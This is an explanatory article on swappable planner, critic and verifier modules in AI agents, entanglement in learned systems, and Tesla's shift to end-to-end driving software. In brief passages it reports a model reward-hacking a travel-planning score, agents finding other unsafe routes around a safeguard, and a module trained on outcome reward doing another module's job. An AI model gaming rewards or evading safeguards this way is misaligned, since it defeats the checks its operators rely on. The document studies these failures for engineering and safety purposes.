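# Swappable planner, critic and verifier modules in AI agents, and their loss under end-to-end training

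## What planner, critic and verifier modules do, and what swapping one means

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps. It chooses an action, such as a database query, reads the result and chooses again. Ordinary code around the model, called the scaffold or harness, decides when to call the model, what to put in its input and what to do with its output. Most agents need three functions. A planner decides what to do next or sets out the steps of the whole task. A critic points out flaws in a plan or result so that another part can improve it. A verifier decides whether to accept the plan or result.

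Developers can give each function its own module, a part with a defined input and output, or train one model to do everything. The choice matters most to the operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, who usually can't control how the developer trained the model inside it. If the modules are separate, the operator can install a better verifier without changing the planner. Otherwise, the operator usually has to wait for the developer's next version.

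### One travel agent, built two ways

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives an example of a medium-difficulty request from TravelPlanner, a standard set of test tasks for agents. Two people want to leave Lake Charles, visit two cities in Texas and spend no more than $4,600. The plan must also obey unstated rules, such as not booking two journeys for the same hour. Early agents rarely succeeded. *TREK* (2026), a newer travel benchmark, cites a final pass rate of 0.6% for TravelPlanner's original agent, which ran on GPT-4-Turbo.

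*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a modular travel-planning system. A search agent collects the available flights, hotels and restaurants, and a constraint manager lists the rules, both those in the request and those of common sense. The Planner then fills every slot of the trip, and the Checker compares the result with the rules. The Checker returns a verdict (valid, invalid or unsatisfiable) and written feedback. If the verdict is "invalid", the Planner tries again using the feedback. If it is "unsatisfiable", another module works out what information is missing and sends the search agent to find it, perhaps in another city. The Checker is therefore both the verifier, because it gives the verdict, and the critic, because it gives the feedback.

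In tests with live web search, this arrangement passed 84% of the time, against 59% for a simpler agent design called ReAct and 27% for a monolithic agent. The gap is not evidence against training, because Choi and colleagues illustrate the monolithic approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose system. The tests don't show how a model trained specifically on travel planning would have done.

*Planner-R1* (2025) takes that other route on the same benchmark. One model alternates between writing text and calling tools until it judges the plan complete, then outputs the plan. Any checking happens in the text the model writes. Code applies the rules only during training, to score finished plans. The trained agent has no Checker for an operator to replace.

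### The two definitions

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, put this contrast into two formulas. They define a pipeline-based agent by

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

Here a is the action the agent finally takes. The letter θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine a neural network's behaviour. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output in each situation, so π_θ is the policy of a language model with weights θ. The term f_pipeline covers everything outside the weights that shapes the action, which in the survey includes both workflow code and prompts. In the travel example, f_pipeline includes the loop that returns a rejected itinerary to the Planner. An operator can rewrite that loop without changing θ.

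For a model-native agent the definition is

π_agent ≡ π_θ

where π_agent is the policy of the agent as a whole and ≡ means that the two are one and the same. The model maps the current state s (the request plus everything that has happened since) straight to an action, which the survey writes as π_θ(a|s). Anyone who wants such an agent to check budgets differently by changing the agent itself has to change θ, and θ also holds the planning. A change aimed at one function can therefore shift others. This condition is called entanglement, and Google engineers summed it up for prediction systems as "changing anything changes everything".

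Most real agents fall somewhere between the two formulas. Sang and colleagues describe capabilities moving into the model's weights step by step, and they expect scaffolding to stay important through a transition they date to 2025–2027. They acknowledge that pipelines are modular and somewhat interpretable, but they criticize handwritten procedures as brittle and poor at handling unforeseen situations.

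The first formula contains a single π_θ, but a scaffold can call several models, or call one model several times with different prompts. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes self-reflection, in which an agent criticises its own plan, from cross-reflection, in which a different agent or model does so. When one model serves as both planner and verifier, the operator can still redirect the verifier's calls to another model. But if the developer updates the shared model, both the planner and the verifier change.

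### ReAct and Reflexion

Two early designs set the pattern for pipeline agents, and Sang and colleagues place both in that category. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) kept the weights of PaLM-540B frozen and prompted it with a handful of worked examples in which a written thought precedes an action and an observation follows it. The thoughts could contain a plan, but they had no effect on the outside world and the model wrote them in the same stream as its actions, so ReAct plans without a separate planner module. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, it beat agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed that interleaving thought and action caused the gains, and traced them instead to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt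 and the test tasks.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turns the score into written advice, which the Actor reads before its next try. In the terms used above, these are an acting agent, a verifier and a critic. No weights change. The roles use the same language model with different prompts, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

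The Evaluator was swappable from the start. Shinn and colleagues tried exact matching against known answers, handwritten rules and a language model as judge. One very simple rule called for reflection if the agent had repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks.

### Training by outcome reward

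Model-native agents get their abilities largely through reinforcement learning on outcomes. The developer lets the model attempt a task many times, scores only the final result, and adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sang and colleagues write the aim as θ* = arg max_θ E_{τ∼π_θ}[R(τ)], which means finding the weights θ* that give the highest average reward R over attempts τ that the model itself produces. An attempt τ includes all the intermediate reasoning, but an outcome reward doesn't score that reasoning separately. If a travel model skips the budget check and the trip happens to come in under budget, it gets the same reward as a model that checked. Developers use this method because they don't have to write out correct procedures step by step, which is laborious for long tasks and sometimes impossible.

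The weakness is that the reward may not measure what the developer wanted. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a case in travel planning. The model learned to call a planning tool that ended the conversation and, with the right arguments, reliably earned a high reward. The researchers had to rewrite the scoring rules. A modular agent can also have a faulty acceptance rule, but the operator can correct it in the running system. Here the faulty rule had already shaped the weights, so correcting it would not change the model without retraining.

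### Replace, harden, test, remove

An operator can replace, harden, test or remove a separate module. Replacing it means substituting another part that does the same job. Hardening it means keeping its job the same but making failures rarer or impossible, for instance by moving a rule from a prompt into code that blocks the forbidden action. The operator can also test the module alone on inputs with known answers, or remove it to see whether its absence causes problems.

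*Soteria* (2026) measured the effect of hardening on simulated airline customer service. With GPT-5.4-mini as the model, unverified plans led to 13 rule violations, and verifying the plans in advance reduced that only to 10. *Soteria* then split the plans into smaller ones and added a monitor that enforces the rules while the agent acts. With the monitor in place, violations fell to zero, and the share of tasks completed without a violation was 60%, compared with 44% at the start. A Gemini model went from 27 violations to zero over the same steps. Each step kept the earlier components, so the figures do not show what the monitor would achieve alone.

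Testing a verifier by itself requires cases whose correct verdict is already known. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for evaluating agents, compares two verifiers on 450 recorded runs that people had labelled as successes or failures, so no agent had to be run again. A language model prompted with all the criteria agreed with the labels 72% of the time and accepted runs too readily. The platform's own verifier agreed 98% of the time. In a complete agent, finding which part caused a failure may be harder. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) does this by following each run through the planner, router, executor and verifier.

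Removing a module is worth trying because modules cost money and some do not improve results. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent with one verifier design, ACCORD, cost 1.7 to 3.0 times as much as plain ReAct without consistently completing more tasks. A different design, which looks for ways a proposed action could be wrong, did help, even on a strong model where ReAct alone completed 77.5% of tasks. Neither design can do much about the most common error in those tests, which is that the agent never proposes a required change. For example, a verifier that checks travel bookings one at a time would miss a night with no hotel.

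### A verifier replaced, in numbers

Suppose the travel agent produces 1,000 plans and 100 of them are bad. A verifier that misses 20% of bad plans lets 20 through. If the operator replaces it with one that misses 5%, only 5 get through, with no retraining and no change to the planner.

The example leaves out the good plans that a verifier rejects. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured both kinds of error on simulated retail tasks. Its verifier saw at most the last eight messages and had no access to the database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). At those rates, 39 of the 100 bad travel plans would pass and more than 150 of the 900 good ones would be rejected. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong booking costs compared with a lost sale. The paper's verifier also ran after the agent had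 acted, too late to prevent a wrong refund or cancellation.

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tested real replacements of this kind in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*. They paired each of four judges with each of four planners on household task plans, again without retraining. The table gives each judge's recall, the percentage of faulty steps it caught.

| Judge | Planner: GPT o4-mini | Planner: DeepSeek-R1 | Planner: Gemini 2.5 | Planner: LLaMA 4 Scout |
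|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 88 | 90 | 85 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65 | 68 | 62 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84 | 86 | 89 | 89 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 76 | 81 | 79 | 75 |

With GPT o4-mini as the planner, swapping the DeepSeek judge for the GPT one raises recall from 65% to 88%, but the share of objections that are justified falls from 99% to 90%. Each judge's recall also varies by 5 or 6 points depending on the planner, even though nobody trained these models together for this task. That variation is small compared with the difference between the best and worst judges.

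The arithmetic of 20 and 5 rests on two assumptions. One is a stable interface, which means the new verifier must accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of output. Suppose the travel-planning agent of Choi and colleagues got a new Checker that could answer only "valid" or "invalid". It might catch more bad plans, but it could not return the verdict that triggers a new search, so the Planner would keep revising an impossible trip.

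The other assumption is that the remaining parts do not depend on the old verifier's behavior. A planner trained against one verifier may have learned to produce plans that this verifier passes, including bad ones, which is called co-adaptation. With such a planner, both the 100 bad plans and the 5% miss rate may change after the swap. Something similar can happen without training. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The finding comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication. Still, it is a clear reason not to count blocked actions and assume that the rest of the agent will behave as before.

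So a diagram with separate boxes shows little about a real agent. It doesn't show whether the operator can change a module or only the developer who holds the weights can, what else changes with it, or whether the change can be tested on the module alone or only by running the whole agent again. It also doesn't show how much more expensive, slower or less effective the agent is than one model trained for the whole job.

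## Google's prediction systems: why changing one learned part changes the rest

The slogan "changing anything changes everything" predates language-model agents. Sculley, Holt and colleagues coined it at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) for prediction systems, which do jobs such as marking emails as spam or deciding whether to show an ad. The paper argues that learned systems accumulate more technical debt than ordinary code does. Technical debt is the extra work that building software quickly creates later. The paper draws on working experience and reports no experiments, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

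Engineers can change one part of an ordinary program safely because they can write down what that part must do. They use machine learning when they can't specify the desired behaviour without data. A learned part therefore has an interface but no full specification. Two models may both return a risk score from 0 to 100, but a 70 from one can mean a much higher risk than a 70 from the other.

### Entangled inputs and combined models

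The paper's basic example is a single model with inputs x₁ to xₙ. Training sets each input's weight based on all the others. If the typical values of x₁ change, or an input is added or removed, retraining may change the weights of the other inputs. Sculley and colleagues extend the principle to learning settings, sampling methods and the choice of training data.

When some of those inputs are the outputs of other models, the problem crosses module boundaries. One way to limit it is to train several models in isolation and combine their answers, but this can create a new dependence. Suppose three classifiers vote on 100 cases. Each gets 10 wrong, but no two fail on the same case, so the majority is always right. An engineer then replaces one of them with a classifier that gets only 5 wrong, but one of the other two also fails on those 5. The majority is now wrong on five cases, even though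 the new classifier makes half as many errors as the old one. A majority vote among three verifiers carries the same risk.

### Corrections that outlive the error

The paper's most useful case for anyone planning a swap is a miscalibrated signal. Suppose a bank has an upstream model that scores each payment's fraud risk 10 points too high. A downstream model uses the score to decide whether to block the payment, which it should do when the true risk is 60 or more. During training, the downstream model learns to subtract 10 from the score. The table shows one payment with a true risk of 65.

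| | Upstream score | Learned adjustment | Final score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 75 | −10 | 65 | Block |
| After the upstream fix | 65 | −10 | 55 | Allow |
| After downstream retraining | 65 | 0 | 65 | Block |

The fix removes the upstream model's error entirely, yet every payment with a true risk from 60 up to 70 now gets through. Testing the upstream model alone would not reveal this. Retraining the downstream model solves the problem, but only if someone knows that model exists and is allowed to retrain it.

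That condition often fails. If a model's predictions sit in a shared log, another team may start using them without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. In the bank, a customer-service team might phone everyone whose logged score exceeds 70. After the fix, it would stop phoning customers whose true risk lies between 60 and 70, and the engineers who made the fix would have no reason to check for this. A hand-set threshold can become outdated in the same way. If an agent's scaffold accepts any plan scoring above 70, it needs a new threshold when the operator installs a verifier that gives lower scores.

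Sometimes engineers build the dependence deliberately. When they have a model for problem A and need one for a slightly different problem A′, they train a small second model that takes the first one's output and corrects it. A third model may then correct the second for problem A″, forming what the paper calls a correction cascade. Each correction fits the errors of the model beneath it, so improving any one model can make the whole system worse. The paper calls this an improvement deadlock, where the team can see how to improve a part but can't use the improved version without redoing everything built on top of it.

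### A captioning system repaired one part at a time

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured what happens when one part of a learned pipeline improves. The test system captioned photographs using three separately trained parts. A Visual Detector listed words for what was in the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000. A Language Model turned the words into 500 likely captions without access to the image. A Caption Reranker then compared the captions with the image and chose one.

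Building better versions of all three parts would have taken a lot of engineering, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to correct each part's output by hand. Workers added and removed words for the detector, removed nonsensical or clumsy captions for the language model, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed the corrected output back into the otherwise unchanged system and had workers rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

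| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Visual Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Visual Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language Model | 59.3% |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the detector's list of activities did not help, because the Language Model could not always use the better list. It produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". The fall from 57.8% to 57.1% is only seven images, so it is weak evidence of harm on average, but individual images give clearer evidence. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the word, the caption got worse, because the Language Model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

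Because the parts were entangled, the system's designers misjudged which one to replace. They had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but improving the reranker helped more. Still, the gains from correcting the three parts separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, and correcting all three together gained 29.1, so on average the improvements did not cancel each other out. The interference showed up in particular images and kinds of correction.

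Nobody retrained the later parts in this study, and the bank example suggests that retraining might have removed some of the trouble.

### Better depth estimates, worse detection

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, did retrain the later parts, and some of the trouble remained. They call the result a self-defeating improvement. Let v be an upstream model, w a downstream model that uses its output, and ℓ the error of each on a fixed test. An engineer replaces v with v′ and then retrains w on the new output to get w′. The improvement is self-defeating if

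ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v) but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w)

that is, if the replaced part is at least as good as before on its own test and the part that depends on it is worse.

Their main experiment used a system like one a self-driving car might contain. An upstream model compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between them. Nearer objects shift more, so ordinary code can turn disparity into a three-dimensional map. Two other models search that map, one for cars and one for pedestrians.

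The researchers trained one version of the upstream model to minimise errors in depth and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second version had a lower average error on the disparity test, 1.21 against 1.28. They then trained detectors of two designs for each version. The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher for detectors that find more of the objects and raise fewer false alarms.

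| Detector | Original upstream model | Better upstream model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four detectors got worse. The car scores fell by only about a point, and the results have no error bars, so the drop of almost seven points for one pedestrian detector is stronger evidence. Every detector improved by 19 points or more when it used true disparities instead of estimates, as the last column shows. Wu and colleagues accept that a better upstream model often helps the models that use it, but they claim that a better test score doesn't guarantee that those models will improve.

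The drop in car detection probably came from a mismatch between the upstream test and the downstream job. The original model had an error of 1.32 within 20 metres but only about 1.1 beyond that. The replacement had an error of about 1.2 at every distance. It had the lower average error because it was better up close, but most cars are far away.

This explanation can't account for the pedestrian results, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the replacement was better. Wu and colleagues suspect that the detector got worse at recognising near pedestrians because it also trained on distant ones, whose shapes the new upstream model rendered less accurately. When the researchers trained only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the better upstream model did raise the scores, from 30.53 to 34.20 for Point-RCNN and from 44.10 to 46.14 for Frustum PointNet. Rerunning the old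 training procedure had not been enough. The researchers had to find the likely cause and change the training data, and even then Point-RCNN only got back to about the 34.42 it had scored before the swap.

The paper puts these cases into a general account. The amount by which a downstream model falls short of the best possible result is the sum of three terms:

- upstream error, which would remain even if the downstream model made the best possible use of its input;
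- approximation error, which arises because the downstream model's design can't represent that best use;
- estimation error, which arises because training on limited data doesn't find the best model the design allows.

An improvement to the upstream model can increase any of these three errors. The car detectors probably suffered from upstream error, and the pedestrian detector from one of the other two. A system with two upstream models can also fail because each is good by itself but a poor match for the other. The three voting classifiers failed in this way.

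### Separate copies or one model

The problem that "changing anything changes everything" can remain even when a large model is split into modules. Separate modules let an operator replace one part, but they don't ensure that the other parts will work as well afterwards. The captioning system and the road-scene system were already modular, and replacing a part with a better one still caused damage elsewhere.

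Some of the remedies in Sculley and colleagues strengthen the boundaries between parts, and others remove them. One way to strengthen a boundary is to keep a frozen, versioned copy of an upstream signal. In the bank example, the blocking model would keep receiving the old scores, which are 10 points too high, until someone had tested it with the new ones. The drawback is that the old copy goes out of date and the team has to maintain both versions. Teams can also restrict who may read a model's output, and they can wrap purchased packages in a common interface to make them easier to replace. Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating a model's outputs so that a score of 70 means the same probability before and after an update.

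For correction cascades, however, the 2015 paper recommends either accepting the extra work of a separate model for the new problem or folding the correction into the original model. Engineers do the latter by giving the original model extra inputs that distinguish the cases and training it to handle all of them. This removes the second model, which could get worse when the first improved. Wu and colleagues likewise note that training the upstream model on the downstream result can sometimes fix a self-defeating improvement. They don't consider this a general solution, because two downstream tasks may require different things from the same upstream model, and because an outside supplier may own one of the parts.

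Merging the parts also means an operator can no longer replace one separately. Undoing a bad change may then require undoing everything released with it, as when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### The principle in language-model agents

The Google paper concerned models that pass numbers to one another and are trained on one another's output. The parts of an agent mostly pass text, and a general-purpose model that reads a plan has usually had no training on that planner's mistakes, which should make swaps safer. But developers also adapt the scaffold to the model by hand, and a prompt or fallback rule can then have the same effect as the bank's "subtract 10".

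*AstaBench* (2025), a set of scientific research tasks for agents, provides evidence of this. Most of the specialised agents tested with GPT-5, including those for answering scholarly questions, analysing data and writing code, did worse than with earlier models. The simple ReAct agent did better with GPT-5, though on most tasks it gained no more than 5% over the older o3. *AstaBench* suggests that GPT-5's training may have suited it to ReAct-style work and made it less adaptable to other arrangements, but people outside OpenAI cannot easily check this.

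Builders of coding agents report the same problem. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them and surveyed 80. They add a companion to the Google slogan, "change nothing, change everything", for cases where a provider updates its model and the agent behaves differently even though the team hasn't changed its own code or prompts. One interviewee said that fallbacks written for a weak model had turned into "shackles" once the model improved, which is a correction cascade with corrections written by people. These are self-reports, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies.

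How much work a swap takes depends partly on who maintains the scaffold. *Build or Adopt?* (2026) compares two agents for testing car software at Volvo. Volvo built one in-house and has to revise its scaffold with every new generation of model. The other uses a general-purpose scaffold whose vendor does most of that work, while Volvo maintains the instructions, the tool descriptions and some subagents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, notes that only firms that supply both the model and the scaffold can adjust the scaffold from their own servers on the day a new model comes out, while everyone else has to test the new model. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a framework for research groups, recommends rerunning the whole evaluation after each change of model. It reports that adding another model from the same family required no changes to the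 scaffold, but adding one from a different family did.

Experiments that add or remove modules give mixed results on how strongly the parts interact. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tried all 32 combinations of five components around a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that require several steps. Tool use alone scored 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding one to four other components lowered that score by 26% to 33% on average. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) found less sensitivity in an agent that operates Android phones. Its success rate fell by 26 percentage points from 79.4% when the task was no longer divided among several agents, but removing any other single component made no significant difference. With only 90 tasks and two runs of each, the study could have missed small effects. The "everything" in the slogan is therefore too strong for some agents,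 at least judging by final scores.

Final scores can also hide a change in what each module does. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained the modules of two question-answering systems together by outcome reward. In one system, a Decomposer splits a hard question into simpler ones, and a much smaller Solver answers them. Training raised accuracy by 31 percentage points, but the share of sub-questions that already contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%, so the Solver often only had to copy it. In the other system, a Reader is supposed to answer from a retrieved passage. When the researchers swapped in passages that implied the opposite answer, the Reader followed them 86% of the time before training but less than 60% of the time afterwards. Ignoring the passage altogether would give about 51%.

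Both systems kept their separate modules but lost much of the benefit of having them. Installing a stronger Solver would help little, since the Decomposer now does much of the solving. If the document collection were updated, the Reader would often still give the old answers.

Cao and colleagues also tested a remedy. For each possible next word v after the text so far, h, they measure how much the module's role instructions change its probability:

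u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

Training then penalises changes to these values from where they started, except for a uniform shift, which does not affect behaviour. With the penalty, the Decomposer put answers into only 14% of its sub-questions, and the Reader followed altered passages 87% of the time. The penalty also lowered the accuracy of the Reader's system from 45% to 38%. In the Decomposer's system, it removed 86% of the gain from training, which suggests that most of that gain had come from the Decomposer doing the Solver's job. Because the penalty is applied during training, usually only the developer can use this method.

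## Tesla's driving software: from written rules to a trained network

In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, argued that the ability to train connected parts together was one of the great strengths of neural networks. Two years earlier, Google's engineers had warned that changing anything changes everything. The essay reports no experiments and doesn't discuss cars, but Tesla later rebuilt its driving software along the lines Karpathy described. US regulators looked into how Tesla's cars behave at stop signs both before and after that change, so public records allow a comparison of how the company repaired the same behaviour in the two kinds of software.

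### Karpathy's case for learned software

In ordinary software, which Karpathy calls Software 1.0, a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into a program. In Software 2.0, a dataset and the skeleton of a neural network replace the source code. The dataset shows what the program should do, and training, which replaces compilation, fills in the weights that the skeleton leaves open. When the finished network fails on a rare case, engineers add more labelled examples of that case and train again instead of writing code for it.

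Karpathy's main argument is that for many problems, collecting examples of the right behaviour is far easier than writing a procedure that produces it. He points to image recognition, speech, translation and the game of Go, where learned programs had overtaken handwritten ones or soon would. He also lists practical advantages. A typical network does the same amount of computation every time it runs, so it can't get stuck in an endless loop. An engineer who needs it to run twice as fast can remove half of its channels, retrain it and accept slightly worse results, which would be very hard to do with a large C++ program.

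Karpathy claims that modules "can meld into an optimal whole". Suppose one network in a car detects objects and another chooses a path. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. If the two networks are connected, engineers can use it to trace a bad path back through the planner into the detector, and adjust both. The detector then learns to be accurate about the things that matter for driving. Karpathy compares this to a web browser that could redesign the system software ten layers below it to load pages faster.

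Karpathy concedes that it is very hard to understand how the resulting networks work. In many fields, he expects a choice between "a 90% accurate model we understand, or 99% accurate model we don't". On these illustrative figures, the second model would appeal to developers because it would make 10 errors in 1,000 decisions instead of 100. But error counts don't measure how predictable the failures are. Engineers can often predict where a model they understand will fail and guard against it, whereas a learned model can "silently fail", for instance by absorbing biases from its training data. Karpathy expects learned software to spread where developers can test results repeatedly and cheaply. They can test driving software this way in simulation, but much less easily on public roads.

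### A rule with seven conditions

Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is Tesla's driver-assistance software. Despite the name, the driver of a customer's car must watch the road and remains responsible for the driving. In October 2020 Tesla released a version with a "rolling stop" feature, which let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every road, without halting. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

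1. the driver had enabled the feature in the settings;
2. the car was approaching an all-way stop;
3. it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
4. it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
5. it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
6. visibility was sufficient;
7. every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

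Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. It disabled the rolling stop with an over-the-air software update to 53,822 cars. Tesla said it knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the feature. The cars already stopped fully whenever one of the conditions failed, for example where one of the roads had a 35 mph limit, so the update only extended existing behaviour.

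Because the conditions are written down, an outsider can also spot flaws in them. The fourth condition, as worded, covers only moving cars, so another car that had arrived first and was waiting at its own stop line would not have switched the feature off, though other code may have handled right of way.

The recall removed a deliberate exception but did not address accidental failures. A car can't stop for a sign it hasn't detected, however clear the rule is. Handwritten driving code had not made stopping reliable by February 2023, when Tesla had to recall all 362,758 cars with the FSD Beta software. The faults Fortune (2023) reported included driving straight on from a turn-only lane and not coming to a complete stop.

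### How version 12 learned to stop

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, livestreamed a drive with a test version of FSD 12. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his claim that version 11 contained more than 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had "basically none of that". Musk said the new version had no lines of code for stopping at stop signs, slowing down for speed bumps or leaving room for cyclists, and had learned to drive from videos recorded by Teslas on the road.

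Tesla began sending version 12 to ordinary customers in late January 2024. In the release notes, as 42how's *End-to-End* relays them, Tesla claimed that a single end-to-end network now replaced the software for driving on city streets, a narrower claim than Musk's. According to the same notes, quoted in Chen's *Tesla’s New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*, Tesla trained the network on "millions of video clips". These descriptions all come from the company, and outsiders can't inspect the code to see how many written rules remain around the network. By late 2026 Tesla had reached version 15, which Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) still describes as an end-to-end driving model.

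Stop signs are a problem for a system that copies people. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team, said during the drive that only 0.5% of drivers in Tesla's data stopped completely. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to stop fully because regulators insisted. On the same drive, the car slowed at one stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Musk also had to intervene when it nearly ran a red light.

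A simplified calculation shows what training a network to stop involves. Let p be the share of video clips in which the driver stops fully, and q the probability of a full stop that the network learns. A standard training rule minimises the loss

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = p. With p at 0.005, the network would stop fully once in every 200 attempts. To change that, an engineer can count each clip of a full stop w times, which moves the best value to

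q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

For the network to come to a full stop half the time, w must be 199. For 99% of the time, it must be about 19,700. It would be simpler to discard the clips of rolling stops or add a separate reward for full stops. A real driving network also produces a whole path rather than a yes-or-no decision, and Musk did not explain which method Tesla used. But with any of these methods, engineers change the training data or the reward, and training then adjusts the network's weights.

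Such a change can have side effects. The one driver in 200 who stops fully may also brake earlier or wait longer, or may have stopped only because someone was crossing. A network trained heavily on those clips can learn these habits too, and might start to hesitate at junctions that have no stop sign. The public evidence doesn't show whether these side effects occurred in Tesla's cars.

### Checking each repair

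A tester could check the 2022 repair by driving an updated car to a quiet all-way stop on a clear day, with every condition on Tesla's list met. If the car came to a complete stop, the exception was gone. A few trials would be fairly convincing, because the feature was either on or off.

No such list exists for a learned habit, so the tester has to count how often the car stops. If the true chance of failing to stop is r, the chance of seeing n full stops in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the car fails to stop less than once in 1,000 times, the tester needs about 3,000 stops without a failure, at a mix of junctions like the one customers meet. When Tesla retrains the network, the old count no longer proves much about the new version. The older software also needed such tests to measure how often it missed a sign, but not to find out whether it would roll through on purpose.

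NHTSA now has to investigate from the outside in this way. In October 2025 it opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.88 million cars and starts from 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Eighteen complaints and one media report alleged that a car had failed to stay stopped at a red light, failed to stop fully, or misread or wrongly displayed the signal. In some of the crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red, so a test that only checked for a full stop would have counted these as successes.

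Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there, but did not say how in its summary. Tesla could have corrected a map, added training examples or written a special rule, and each would carry a different risk of changing what the car does elsewhere.

In 2022, a single page was enough to explain the rolling stop, but in December 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla for much more detail. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency requested a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with what the system perceived, what it planned to do and what it showed the driver. It also requested a description of every relevant change to the system since production began, along with any planned for the next 120 days. NHTSA also asked about a feature called "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control"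 and how the software resolves conflicts between its maps and its cameras.

Tesla asked NHTSA for more time in an investigation of its self-driving technology because a keyword search had left 8,313 records for staff to review by hand (NHTSA, 2026). The agency moved the deadline from January 19 to February 23, 2026 (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). The public can check much less than the regulator can. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that, in a separate investigation of how FSD copes with poor visibility, nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

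Drivers can't rely on the car's screen as an independent check either. Teslarati reports that in version 15 the model that steers the car also generates the overhead picture on the screen, so the same mistake may appear in both the steering and the picture.

### What the investigations had found by late 2026

NHTSA upgraded the visibility case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Investigators will assess whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the case covers 3.2 million vehicles and cites a Reuters report that the upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its timeline, which runs to October 2026, lists no outcome for the traffic-violation case. In October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, of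 which there are about 1,000, break the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

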